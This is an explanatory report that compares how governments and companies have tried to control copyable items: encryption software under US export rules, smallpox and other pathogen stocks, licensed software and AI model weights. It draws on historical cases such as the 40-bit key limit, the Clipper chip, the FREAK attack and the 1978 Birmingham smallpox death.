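# Controlling things that can be copied: encryption software, pathogen stocks, licensed software and AI model weights

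## What makes an item copyable, and where can a control act?

A copyable item costs very little to duplicate compared with making the first one, and the duplicate works as well as the original. Governments and companies have tried to restrict such items when they were dangerous, valuable or both. They meet much the same difficulty each time because everyone who has a working copy (a holder) can supply the next one. Encryption software, stocks of dangerous pathogens, commercial software and AI model weights are four cases with quite different histories.

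Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Businesses and consumers wanted it to protect their information, while police and intelligence agencies wanted to keep their access to what people stored and sent. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) describes this as the controversy of the whole decade in the United States. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its sale abroad. New America, a think tank that supports encryption, says in its statement *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history* that policymakers had accepted the wide use of strong encryption by the end of the 1990s.

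A pathogen stock is a laboratory's store of a virus or bacterium, typically frozen in vials. A trace of it is enough to grow more. In the United States, only registered laboratories may hold the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as select agents. There were 292 such laboratories on average between 2004 and 2010, according to a government report cited in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014). *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51 laboratories worldwide were working at the highest containment level in 2023, and at least thousands at the level below it.

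The buyer of commercial software usually gets a licence to run the program on certain terms, for instance on one computer. A copy made without permission runs just as well unless the vendor has built in something to stop it. Varian (2005), in *Copying and Copyright*, cites a trade association's estimate that 36% of personal computer software was pirated, and adds that the size of an illicit trade is notoriously hard to estimate.

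Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell hosted access, so customers use the model over a network without receiving the file. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 this way in July 2026, and Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day of the release that seven providers were already offering it.

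### The first copy and the next one

Digital copies are indistinguishable from the original and cost almost nothing to make and distribute (*Bundling Information Goods*), but the first copy can be expensive. Closed AI models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and that figure may be too low for the leading companies. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, including ideas that failed. Spending has grown a great deal since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, including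 the cost of serving customers, at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The Kimi K3 file is 1.56 terabytes. It fits on one ordinary disk drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about three and a half hours.

Someone who has a copy of an item may still be unable to use it. A model of that size needs a cluster of advanced chips with enough memory to hold it, and a vial of virus is of little use to someone who cannot culture it safely. A complement is a scarce thing needed to make or use an item. Encryption programs and office software need hardly any complement beyond a computer, which is one reason to expect different outcomes in the four cases. Pathogens fit the definition of a copyable item least well, because most occur naturally and the "first copy" cost is that of finding, isolating or engineering a strain.

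Recovering a stolen file, unlike recovering a stolen painting, does little to undo the theft, because the thief may have made another copy and the owner has no way to check. An escape is therefore permanent for practical purposes. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which says that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a model once its weights are available for download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also treats open release as irreversible, because users can alter the model and pass it on where the developer cannot see. Delaying a model's escape may still reduce the harm, since an old model loses much of its value when better ones appear, but a virus that has spent decades in a freezer can be as dangerous as ever.

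### How control is lost

A leak occurs when a copy gets out against the holder's will, through theft, an insider or an accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of stolen model weights, although intruders had broken into other systems at leading AI companies. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no weights have been stolen, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a thief has good reason to keep quiet.

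An item can spread without theft if one holder chooses to publish it, however cautious the others are. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this happens too often even when every holder means well. If several holders care only about the common good and each can publish alone, their estimates of the benefit will still differ by chance. Publication then depends on the most optimistic holder, who is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefit. Adding holders makes an extreme estimate more likely, so the number of holders matters however well they guard their copies.

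The remaining route is reconstruction, which means making an equivalent without obtaining a copy. A programmer can write an encryption program from published mathematics, and a laboratory can build some viruses from synthetic DNA. An AI developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one (distillation), or learn from the leaders which approaches work. If most of the original expense was exploration, a follower can skip much of it. Denain and Wu expected final training runs to therefore make up a larger share of a follower's research computing, and checked the accounts of two smaller Chinese companies. MiniMax's share was 22.6%, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, which fitted the expectation. Z.ai's share of 12.3% did not clearly fit, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

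### Where a control can act

There are five points in the life of a copyable item at which a government or company can intervene.

| Point | What the control does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Making | Restricts who can produce the item or an equivalent, often through a complement | Limits on sales of advanced chips; screening of DNA orders |
| Keeping | Leaves every known copy with named and vetted holders, under guard and on record (custody) | Registration of laboratories; security around a developer's servers |
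| Transferring | Requires permission before a copy changes hands or crosses a border | Export licences |
| Using | Lets the item work only on certain conditions | Activation codes; hosted access |
| Pursuit after escape | Finds holders of escaped copies, then penalises them or removes the copies | Copyright suits; demands that websites take files down |

Custody is the strictest of these controls, but it covers only the copies on record, so it misses any undeclared copy. It also does nothing to prevent reconstruction, which requires no access to an existing copy. Controls on making can slow reconstruction as long as the complement stays scarce, and that scarcity can also limit what a thief does with a stolen copy.

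Controls on transfer are mostly export laws. The International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses* defines an export licence as a government document that permits a specific export transaction, and adds that about 95% of items exported from the United States do not need one. To find out whether they need a licence, exporters first check a control list, which describes sensitive items by their technical characteristics. The American list for goods with both civilian and military uses has ten categories, each with five product groups, one of which is software, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* page. The need for a licence also depends on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Bureau of Industry and Security guidance warns that even low-technology consumer goods can require a licence if the buyer or the country is of concern.

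Export controls developed around physical goods passing through customs. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes American encryption rules of the early 1990s as concentrated at international transmission points and increasingly ineffective at stopping the spread of encryption. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, finds a similar weakness in controls on AI. Models, algorithms and training data nearly always move by electronic transfer, which licensing authorities can hardly see, so they have to rely on audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Export rules also generally exempt software and information already in the public domain, so deliberately publishing an item can both make it available to everyone and remove it from control.

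### Finding a breach and making it costly

Verification is finding out whether people keep a rule, and enforcement is penalizing those who break it. Arms control specialists divide the work further, and Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* uses "monitoring" for gathering data and "verification" for the political judgement on whether a party is complying. Ifft explains that inspectors who find a forbidden item can report a breach, but those who find nothing should be careful about certifying compliance, because they may have gone to the wrong site or at the wrong time. This asymmetry is worst for copyable items, because a forbidden copy may be a file on a drive in a drawer.

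Detection without consequences achieves little. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects the gains to outweigh whatever follows. Roberts returned to this problem nearly four decades later in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. One response Iklé considered was for the injured country to take military measures to restore the position it would have had without the agreement. That country can match extra missiles with missiles of its own. It may also be able to match a rival's copy of a model, but it cannot restore a situation in which few people had a copy.

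Timing therefore matters more than usual. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. If monitors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, Daley writes, they have "information, not a warning". Daley proposes checks during training and penalties agreed beforehand, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access. The proposal depends on both countries wanting the agreement, which Daley assumes without trying to establish.

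### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose that each holder has a yearly chance p of losing a copy. One holder gets through a year without loss with probability 1 − p. If losses are independent, n holders all get through t years with probability

(1 − p)^(nt)

The exponent is the number of holder-years, so doubling the holders lowers the chance of containment as much as doubling the time. With a yearly risk of p = 1% per holder, two holders have about an 82% chance of keeping the item contained for ten years, and fifty holders have less than 1%. For fifty holders to do as well as two, each would have to cut its yearly risk 25-fold, to about 0.04%.

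Klotz and Sylvester apply this formula to laboratories that might make bird flu viruses transmissible between mammals. They found four undetected or unreported infections of laboratory workers in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year, which gives an 18% chance of at least one escape from ten laboratories in ten years. With a rate of 2.4%, derived from an early official assessment of a planned facility in Kansas, the chance is 91%. Four events are a thin basis for any rate, and Klotz and Sylvester were arguing for a ban on this research. A later estimate by Klotz, which Cohen and colleagues cite, has 14 laboratories at 0.3% a year and a five-year risk of 15.8%. (The formula gives 19% for those inputs, so the published estimate presumably involved something more.)

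Assuming that holders fail independently can make the estimate wrong in either direction. Holders often share a weakness, such as the same software flaw, and then tend to fail together. At the extreme, if all fifty holders fail in the same years or not at all, they are no riskier than one holder, and the chance of containment over ten years rises from under 1% to about 90%. Not knowing the true rate has a similar effect. If all fifty share a yearly risk that is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average is still 1%, but the chance of containment is about 30%.

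Within a single holder, the error is usually in the other direction and understates the risk. Multiplying the failure rates of a laboratory's safety barriers makes it look extremely safe, but one careless person or one power cut can defeat several barriers at once. The first assessment of the Kansas facility implied about a 70% chance of release over fifty years, and a revised one reduced this to 0.11%. Klotz and Sylvester recount that the National Research Council committee that reviewed the revision objected to its "inappropriate treatment of dependencies", among other faults. Thieves complicate the estimate further, because they look for the weakest holder and try harder as the item becomes more valuable. The formula therefore helps explain why numbers matter, but it is a poor way to forecast any particular escape.

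### What it means for a control to hold up

Four measures are more useful for judging a control than perfect containment. That test is too strict, and perhaps no control passes it in the long run.

The number of holders is the most direct of the four measures, though any count is a minimum because it leaves out undeclared copies. Delay is how much later the item spread than it would have without the control. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) names delaying the spread of strong encryption as one of the two primary purposes of American export controls, so the fact that encryption eventually spread does not by itself mean they failed. Delay is the hardest of the four to measure because it requires guessing what would have happened without the control.

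Whom a control keeps out can matter more than how many people it keeps out. According to a National Academies summary, American policy aimed to deny the benefits of secret communication to foreign adversaries in particular. A rule that stopped only law-abiding customers would have failed to do that, however few copies got abroad. The Kimi K3 licence has the opposite aim. It requires large hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before commercial use, but doesn't restrict anyone else's access to the file.

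The last measure is the burden on legitimate users, which includes fees, paperwork, weaker products and research that people give up. Some of this burden exists even when a control works as intended. A National Academies discussion of information products notes that charging a royalty to recover the cost of making the first copy raises the price above what it costs society to supply another, so some people go without something that would have cost almost nothing to give them. For AI, Brockmann at SIPRI judges that export controls could not cover every transfer of general-purpose models and training data without seriously disrupting development and trade.

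## Did US export rules keep strong encryption from spreading?

American encryption rules restricted only the software's export. Anyone in the United States could write, buy and use encryption of any strength, though the government had wanted more control. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe cryptography as almost entirely a military field until the 1970s, when two developments brought it into public view. IBM designed a cipher that the government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and academic researchers, including Diffie, invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without agreeing on a secret key beforehand.

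The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, tried to restrain encryption research. One of its employees warned a professional society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. According to the National Research Council, the speakers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. The NSA also hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on research and publication, but the committee proposed only that authors submit papers voluntarily. The government could still restrict encryption products, because an existing law let it control their export.

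### Licences and the 40-bit key

For decades after the Second World War, encryption had few civilian buyers, and the government kept it on the US Munitions List along with weapons. A company that wanted to sell an encryption product abroad needed a State Department licence for that product and that customer, and the NSA advised on the decision. Approval could take weeks or months. Naming the customer was also difficult, because software companies sold through resellers and often did not know who the final buyer was. The National Research Council, which studied the rules at Congress's request, adds that no court could review a refusal and that the reasons were sometimes secret. The State Department also did not have to consider whether a foreign company already sold the same thing.

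There were exceptions. Banks could buy products of any strength for money transactions, and American-controlled companies could usually get a licence to use strong encryption in their foreign offices. No regulation mentioned these foreign-office licences, so companies could not count on getting one. One company was still waiting more than a year after officials told it that approval would be a formality.

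The first large concession came in 1992, when the NSA agreed to quick approval for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. (The National Research Council's chronology names the Software Publishers Association as the other party. Diffie and Landau name RSA Data Security, which owned the two approved ciphers, RC2 and RC4.) Software that qualified moved to the Commerce Department's more lenient list, and the government reviewed it only once. To check that a product used the cipher properly, the State Department sent the vendor test data and a key, then compared the vendor's encrypted result with the correct one. The program also had to prevent users from altering the encryption, and any public key used to agree on the secret key could have at most 512 bits.

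A key is a number that the cipher combines with the message, and a key of n bits can take 2ⁿ different values. If the cipher itself has no weakness, an attacker has to try the keys one after another, and on average finds the right one halfway through. Each extra bit doubles the work. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, and a computer that tests a million keys a second would try them all in about 13 days. DES uses 56-bit keys, and the sixteen extra bits multiply the work by 65,536, so the same computer would need about 2,300 years to do the same. For 128-bit keys, it would need about 10²⁵ years.

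The National Research Council could find no specific analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could find a 40-bit key in about a month. Companies need to keep product plans secret for longer than that, and personnel records for longer still, so the limit gave them poor protection against anyone who had picked out a particular message. But if even a few per cent of the world's messages had used 40-bit encryption, it would have been a fairly serious obstacle to the NSA in searching everyone's messages. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record a message, so it cannot spend days finding the key first.

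### Letting copies out and keeping a way in

In 1993 the government tried a different approach, the Clipper chip, which it proposed as a replacement for DES. The chip used an 80-bit cipher, far stronger than anything the government allowed for ordinary export, but had a built-in way for the government to read messages. Under this system, called key escrow, federal agencies would hold the keys in separate parts, which investigators with legal authority could combine. Strong encryption could then spread without preventing surveillance. The government adopted Clipper as an official standard, but few people bought it. Buyers in the United States could legally choose encryption without a government key, and criminals and foreign governments had the most reason to do so.

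In 1995 the administration applied the same idea to export permission, offering easier export for software with keys of up to 64 bits if the owner deposited the keys in escrow. At the end of 1996 President Clinton made a larger change, moving all but specifically military encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), companies could for two years export 56-bit products that gave the government no access, if they promised to build or sell "recoverable" products as well. Recoverable products let officials with legal authority read a message without the user's cooperation or knowledge. Each company had to submit a business plan with milestones, and its permission lapsed after six months unless it was keeping to the plan.

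The move to the Commerce Department brought limited change. Commerce rules normally consider whether foreigners can buy an equivalent elsewhere and don't restrict published software, but the 1996 rule applied neither provision to encryption. Clinton declared that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that courts could not examine the question without exposing classified information. According to Diffie and Landau, the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce along with the work.

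Most computer companies rejected the recovery condition, according to The Independent's early 1997 news report *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US*. In September 1998, before the two years were up, the government allowed freer export of products with keys of up to 56 bits. By then the campaign had done some damage to the companies whose cooperation it needed. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, quote a presidential advisory group that found that foreign governments and competitors were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door. The export category for recoverable products remained until 2008, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Simplification* removed it as obsolete.

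Clipper and key recovery failed for much the same reason. Built-in access is a control on use, and it affects only people who use the product that contains it. The government could have closed that gap by banning other encryption within the United States, but Diffie and Landau write that nobody seriously tried to get such a law through Congress.

### Breaking the exportable keys in public

While the government negotiated over key lengths, computers became fast enough to break encryption that used the permitted ones. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, found the 40-bit key to a mock order that someone had sent to Netscape's online shop in the browser's "secure" mode. It took him eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and he noted that many people had access to as much computing power. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts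 Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with one graphics computer that cost $83,000.

In January 1997, RSA Data Security started a series of contests to break encryption keys. Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 of the university's idle machines to test 100 billion keys an hour, and announced the solution to the 40-bit challenge three and a half hours after it opened (Goldberg 1997, *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*). The 56-bit challenges took longer. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* lists how long each attempt took and how much of the key space it searched.

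| Date | Key | Means | Time | Keys tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40-bit | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days | Just over half |
| January 1997 | 40-bit | About 250 idle workstations | 3.5 hours | About a third |
| First half of 1997 | 56-bit DES | Volunteers' computers, up to 14,000 in a day | About 90 days | 52% |
| Early 1998 | 56-bit DES | Volunteers' computers | 39 days | 88% |
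| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours | 25% |
| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | The same machine and volunteers' computers | Under 23 hours | 22% |

The purpose-built machine belonged to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which spent less than $250,000 on it. It tested 88 billion keys a second. The search took 56 hours, partly by luck, because the machine found the right key after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. Testing every 56-bit key at that speed would take a little over nine days, and the average search would take under five. (*The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) gives an average of 4.5 days.) A machine that tested 40-bit keys as fast would try them all in about 12 seconds. Most of the cost was one-time research and design, according to the technology company Rambus, so a second machine would have been cheaper.

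None of this surprised cryptographers, since Diffie and Martin Hellman had published a design in 1977 for a $20 million machine that would find one DES key a day. But officials had been saying that breaking a single DES message would take months on a multimillion-dollar network of computers, and the Foundation built its machine to prove them wrong. Diffie pointed out at the time that the earlier volunteer efforts were less threatening. A search that involves thousands of people on the Internet can't be hidden, so it is no use for reading real secrets. A private machine can be used in secret, and a foreign government or a large criminal group could afford one.

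Peter Trei, who helped design RSA's contests, believes they were important in bringing about the 2000 relaxation of export rules. He is not a neutral judge, but the sequence of events is consistent with his view. The government freed 56-bit exports two months after the machine's success, when customers already wanted 128 bits.

### How strong encryption got abroad anyway

The best-known case of strong encryption spreading despite the export rules is Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program released in 1991 by Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer with no earlier experience in cryptography. It was free, combined several well-known ciphers and methods, and used keys far longer than the rules permitted. Copies reached other countries over the Internet almost at once. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for more than a year, and prosecutors dropped the case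 in early 1996 without giving a reason.

Diffie and Landau suggest that the explanation is a book in which MIT Press had published PGP's complete source code, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. Source code is the text that programmers write and a computer turns into a working program. The government did not challenge the publication. To do so, it would have had to argue that a book lacked constitutional protection because a machine could read it. The 1996 rule then explicitly left printed source code unregulated but required a licence to export the same code on a diskette, although the government reserved the option of controlling "scannable" print later. In 1997 PGP's supporters deliberately used this gap by taking printed source code for a new version out of the United States. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and built a working program from the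 code. Meanwhile, Daniel Bernstein, Peter Junger and Philip Karn challenged the distinction between paper and disk in court.

On the Internet, nobody knew what counted as an export. If an American posted a program on a computer in the United States and a foreigner downloaded it, either the posting or the download might have been the offence. The National Research Council found no formal answer, but it did find a 1994 State Department letter that seemed to accept posting a program if the computer admitted only users from the United States and Canada. The letter's alternative was to keep the program in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, with a notice that it was for Americans and Canadians only.

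Most foreign encryption products were developed abroad rather than copied from American software. The company Trusted Information Systems began counting encryption products around the world in 1993, and by December 1997 it had found 656 from 29 foreign countries. Hoffman and colleagues continued the count and reached 805 products from 35 countries in May 1999. At least 167 of them used ciphers that could take longer keys than DES. Some of these ciphers were also foreign. 54 products used IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key, and 12 used a Canadian cipher. Developers abroad were reconstructing the technology on a large scale, and a rule about copies leaving the United States could not restrict that work.

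Companies could also divide the work so that no controlled item crossed the border. An American firm could legally sell a program without encryption to a foreign firm, which would add the encryption and resell the result. RSA Data Security announced a partnership with the Chinese government in which Chinese scientists would write new encryption software. The NSA and the State Department tried to limit such arrangements by claiming control over programs that had no encryption but had a socket where a user could plug some in.

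The survey figures count products rather than users, and a lobbying group, Americans for Computer Privacy, helped pay for the 1999 study. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products to be as good as American ones on average. The National Research Council had looked at brochures and manuals from the earlier survey and found many unsound products. One British program accepted keys a single character long, and a Danish one restricted the characters in its keys, so many users would get less than 40 bits of real protection. The surveyors had obtained copies of fewer than a tenth of the products. The Council did not think American security products were any better on average, so the main lesson is that having a strong cipher does not guarantee secure communications.

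### The rules since 2000

By 1999 a bill to loosen the controls had passed all five House committees that dealt with it. In September the administration announced that it would change the regulations itself, which let it decide the details. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January. Companies could now sell encryption of any key length to any foreign individual or business after a technical review, and could ship after 30 days if the government had not responded. They could also sell "retail" products to foreign governments. For source code that was free to use, the author only had to send the government a copy or an Internet address. Posting the code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden country. Exports to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained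 banned.

Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the change besides the bill in Congress. Online commerce needed encryption. Programmers around the world were writing open-source software, which had no single manufacturer for the government to hold responsible. The courts might have struck down the limits on source code. The military also wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which would be insecure as long as the export rules discouraged companies from securing it. Europe added pressure in June 2000 by freeing encryption trade among its members and close partners. The United States followed in October, when it dropped the 30-day wait and the separate treatment of government customers for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

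The new rules still required licences for sales to most foreign governments, and they excluded equipment for protecting large communication networks from the retail category. Diffie and Landau identify national communication systems as the main target of American interception. The government gave up trying to keep strong encryption from small users but kept its controls on sales of specialised equipment by a few suppliers to a few large, identifiable customers, which are much easier to police.

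Bureau of Industry and Security regulations still require a licence to send most encryption items anywhere except Canada, but a standing exception covers nearly all of them. For less sensitive products, the Bureau's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) replaced the 30-day wait with a registration and a yearly report. In March 2021, the Bureau ended the yearly report for many mass-market products and the e-mail notice for most public source code, according to the law firm Goodwin (2021). Another law firm, WSGR, cites an official estimate that this would cut the number of reports by 60%. Anyone who publishes source code with non-standard encryption must still notify the government. Network infrastructure equipment, unpublished source code and products made to order for governments still need a classification request, and exporters must report sales twice a year, according to the Bureau's *License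 Exception ENC* guidance.

### What the rules delayed

If the aim was to keep strong ciphers inside the United States, the rules had failed before the mid-1990s. The National Research Council thought that hundreds of thousands of people probably knew how to download encryption programs from the Internet. Major powers designed their own ciphers, so they did not need American ones. The Council also noted that the states that most worried American intelligence were the least likely to have qualms about pirating American software. This evidence suggests that the rules stopped few of the intended targets who tried to get strong encryption.

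Most people didn't seek out strong encryption and used whatever came with their software. The export rules affected them much more than the people who looked for it. American companies made most of the world's popular software, and a 1996 joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose program with encryption from a foreign manufacturer. A separate program such as PGP was less convenient, and large businesses were reluctant to depend on free software with no established vendor. So when Netscape or Microsoft weakened the encryption in a product, few customers added stronger encryption themselves.

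The companies complied because they needed products they could export. Diffie and Landau write that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a second, stronger version for Americans was expensive, less because of the programming than because the company had to market, support and maintain both versions. Foreign customers would also see that they were getting the weaker one. Many companies therefore sold the weak version to everyone.

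Netscape made two versions of its browser, but far more Americans used the weaker one because it was easier to get. The boxed version, on sale in the United States and Canada, offered keys of up to 128 bits. The version on the Internet had 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it. Windows NT 4.0 shipped worldwide with a 40-bit module. American users could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected that many would not. The FBI, which favoured restrictions, told the Council that export controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption within the United States. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, reach the same conclusion, and they believe that by the 1990s the government valued the domestic effect at least as much as the foreign one.

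The length of the delay is harder to establish. Americans could buy the 128-bit Netscape browser by February 1996, but the general public abroad could not legally get it until January 2000, a delay of nearly four years for one important product. Diffie and Landau say that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years, though for most of those forty years there was little civilian demand for encryption to suppress.

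Weak demand may also account for much of the later delay. The National Research Council pointed out that Americans hardly used encryption either, although they were free to, and thought that indifference and export rules were probably both responsible. Comparing the United States with other countries can't separate the two causes, because the rules had weakened the products that Americans used. The period after 2000 is better evidence. Writing once the rules had gone, Diffie and Landau still described the encrypted share of the world's communications as minuscule. They blamed politics as well as the difficulty and expense of building encryption into whole systems. The rules probably did delay the spread of strong encryption by several years, but for some of that time it would have been little used even without them.

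Whether the delay was worthwhile depends partly on intelligence outsiders cannot see. Supporters of the controls said a significant share of intercepted traffic was still unencrypted. The National Research Council's committee was better placed than most to judge, because thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances and many had served in government. It concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It wanted the government to relax the controls progressively, starting by making 56-bit DES easy to export, but did not ask for their abolition.

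### Who paid for the delay

The export rules also burdened legitimate users. A multinational company wanted to protect files at its support offices in China, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the usual allowance for American-controlled offices did not apply. Intruders copied the multinational's papers and computer files. Until 1996, travellers who carried an encryption program on a laptop needed a temporary export licence, and the government took two years to issue the simple rule that exempted them. Kerberos, a program that checks the identity of people logging in to a network, was supposed to be exportable because it was not mainly for secrecy. But it contained some encryption code, and most sites that distributed it removed that code to be safe, which made it less useful for checking identity.

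Some sales went to foreign competitors. Hoffman and colleagues repeat the advisory group's example of Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. In about four years it gained half of the European market for Internet banking software. By then encryption brought in a tenth or less of its revenue, so the American companies had also lost the other business that came with it. Brokat is a single example chosen by critics of the rules, and in 1996 the Council found that foreign vendors had not yet filled the gap the rules had opened.

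The last harm from the rules became public in March 2015, fifteen years after they changed, when researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on which cipher to use. In the 1990s websites had to support the weak export ciphers so that foreign customers' browsers could connect, and many still supported them long after anyone needed to. An attacker who controlled part of the network between the browser and the website could alter the browser's opening message so that the website replied with an export-grade public key of 512 bits. Some widely used browsers had a flaw that made them accept this short key, which they had not requested. The attacker could then work out the matching private key and read or change everything that followed.

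The State Department had made the 512-bit limit a condition of quick approval in 1992. To break a 512-bit key, an attacker has to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. The first public team to do this for a 512-bit number, in 1999, needed 292 computers, a Cray supercomputer and about seven months, according to Clayton. By 2015 anyone could do it in hours on rented computers. Because many websites used the same short key for long periods, breaking it once exposed many connections.

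A second attack, Logjam, followed in May 2015. It targeted a different method of agreeing on keys, the one Diffie and Hellman invented. It exploited a flaw in the connection standard itself, so even browsers without programming errors were vulnerable. Most of the affected websites used the same 512-bit prime number. After about a week of calculations on that number, an attacker could break each connection in roughly a minute. Browser makers responded to both attacks by refusing short keys, which cut off some old websites and devices that supported nothing longer.

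## How are dangerous pathogen stocks kept in few hands?

Smallpox virus had far fewer holders than encryption software, and nearly all of them agreed to give it up. The disease killed about 30% of the people who caught it, and a vaccination campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO) ended its natural spread in 1977. After that, the main remaining danger was the virus in laboratory freezers. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of WHO's official history of the campaign, describes the search, begun in 1975, to find out which laboratories had it. WHO staff asked 181 countries, wrote to the directors of 823 virus laboratories and searched an index of medical journals for anyone who had published work on the virus. Seventy-four laboratories said they had it. China did not reply, but a laboratory in Beijing also had the virus.

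Many of these laboratories had kept a sample only to compare with material from suspected cases. Their staff were vaccinated, so they considered the virus less dangerous than some of their other stocks. WHO asked the laboratories to destroy the virus or send it to one of two smallpox centres, at the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta and a research institute in Moscow. Fifty-seven of the 74 agreed. Eighteen laboratories still had the virus at the end of 1977, seven at the end of 1979, and only Atlanta and Moscow at the end of 1983.

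Tucker (2009) points out in *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* that WHO could not compel anyone to give up smallpox virus or check whether they had, so the process relied on good faith. It worked largely because the virus was becoming less useful to the people who held it, as there was little smallpox left to diagnose. WHO also published containment standards in 1977 that were expensive to meet, and even the institutes in Atlanta and Moscow took more than three years to build and test suitable laboratories. South Africa's health ministry, among the last to object, lost its main argument for keeping the virus when researchers copied the viral DNA in separate fragments, which they could study without the virus itself.

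Cutting the number of holders from 75 to two greatly lowered the risk of an escape. If each holder had the 0.2% yearly risk that Klotz and Sylvester estimated for high-containment laboratories, the chance of at least one escape in ten years would be about 78% with 75 holders and about 4% with two. The risk was probably higher in the laboratories of the 1970s. An infection from a London laboratory led to two deaths in 1973, and another person died in Birmingham in 1978.

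### The Birmingham death

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory. She fell ill with smallpox in August 1978 and died on 11 September. Her mother also caught the disease but recovered. The head of the laboratory, Professor Bedson, died by suicide.

*Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (Shooter, 1980) reports that a British inspector visited the laboratory in February 1976 and relied heavily on Bedson's assurances. Bedson had named four people who would handle the virus. By 1978 a doctoral student not among the four was doing the experiments unsupervised, and did some of the work outside the safety cabinet. The laboratory had also received 22 more strains from London without telling the committee that had recommended its approval. The approval required Bedson to report such changes,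 but the system was voluntary and the British authorities had not inspected again.

Moving the virus into fewer laboratories may have added to the danger. WHO told Bedson in 1977 that his laboratory would not be one of the few to keep the virus, and he agreed to stop by the end of 1978. Shooter found that the laboratory was hurrying to examine the 22 strains before the deadline, and believed that one of them had infected Parker. WHO inspectors visited in May 1978 and had "considerable reservations" about the facilities. WHO asked for better procedures but let the work continue, partly because it valued the research. One inspector later advised the laboratory to upgrade or stop as soon as possible. Bedson received this advice on 24 August, the day doctors diagnosed Parker.

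The university disputed much of Shooter's account, and a court dismissed the safety regulator's case against it. How the virus reached Parker remains unexplained.

Eight European laboratories still had smallpox virus at the end of 1978, and five of them gave it up within a year. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox* attributes this to Bedson's death and the press coverage. The deaths in Birmingham helped persuade some laboratories that had refused earlier requests to give up the virus, but most of the reduction had come before then, when the number of holders fell from 75 to 18.

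### Why two stocks of smallpox remain

In 1986 a WHO expert committee recommended destroying the last two stocks of smallpox virus in October 1987. Later target dates were the end of 1993, June 1996 and June 1999. The committee voted again in January 1999. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) records that five of the nine members wanted immediate destruction, two wanted destruction after a review in five years, and two wanted to keep the virus indefinitely. Four months later the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, approved a three-year research programme instead. In 2002 it extended the programme without an end date.

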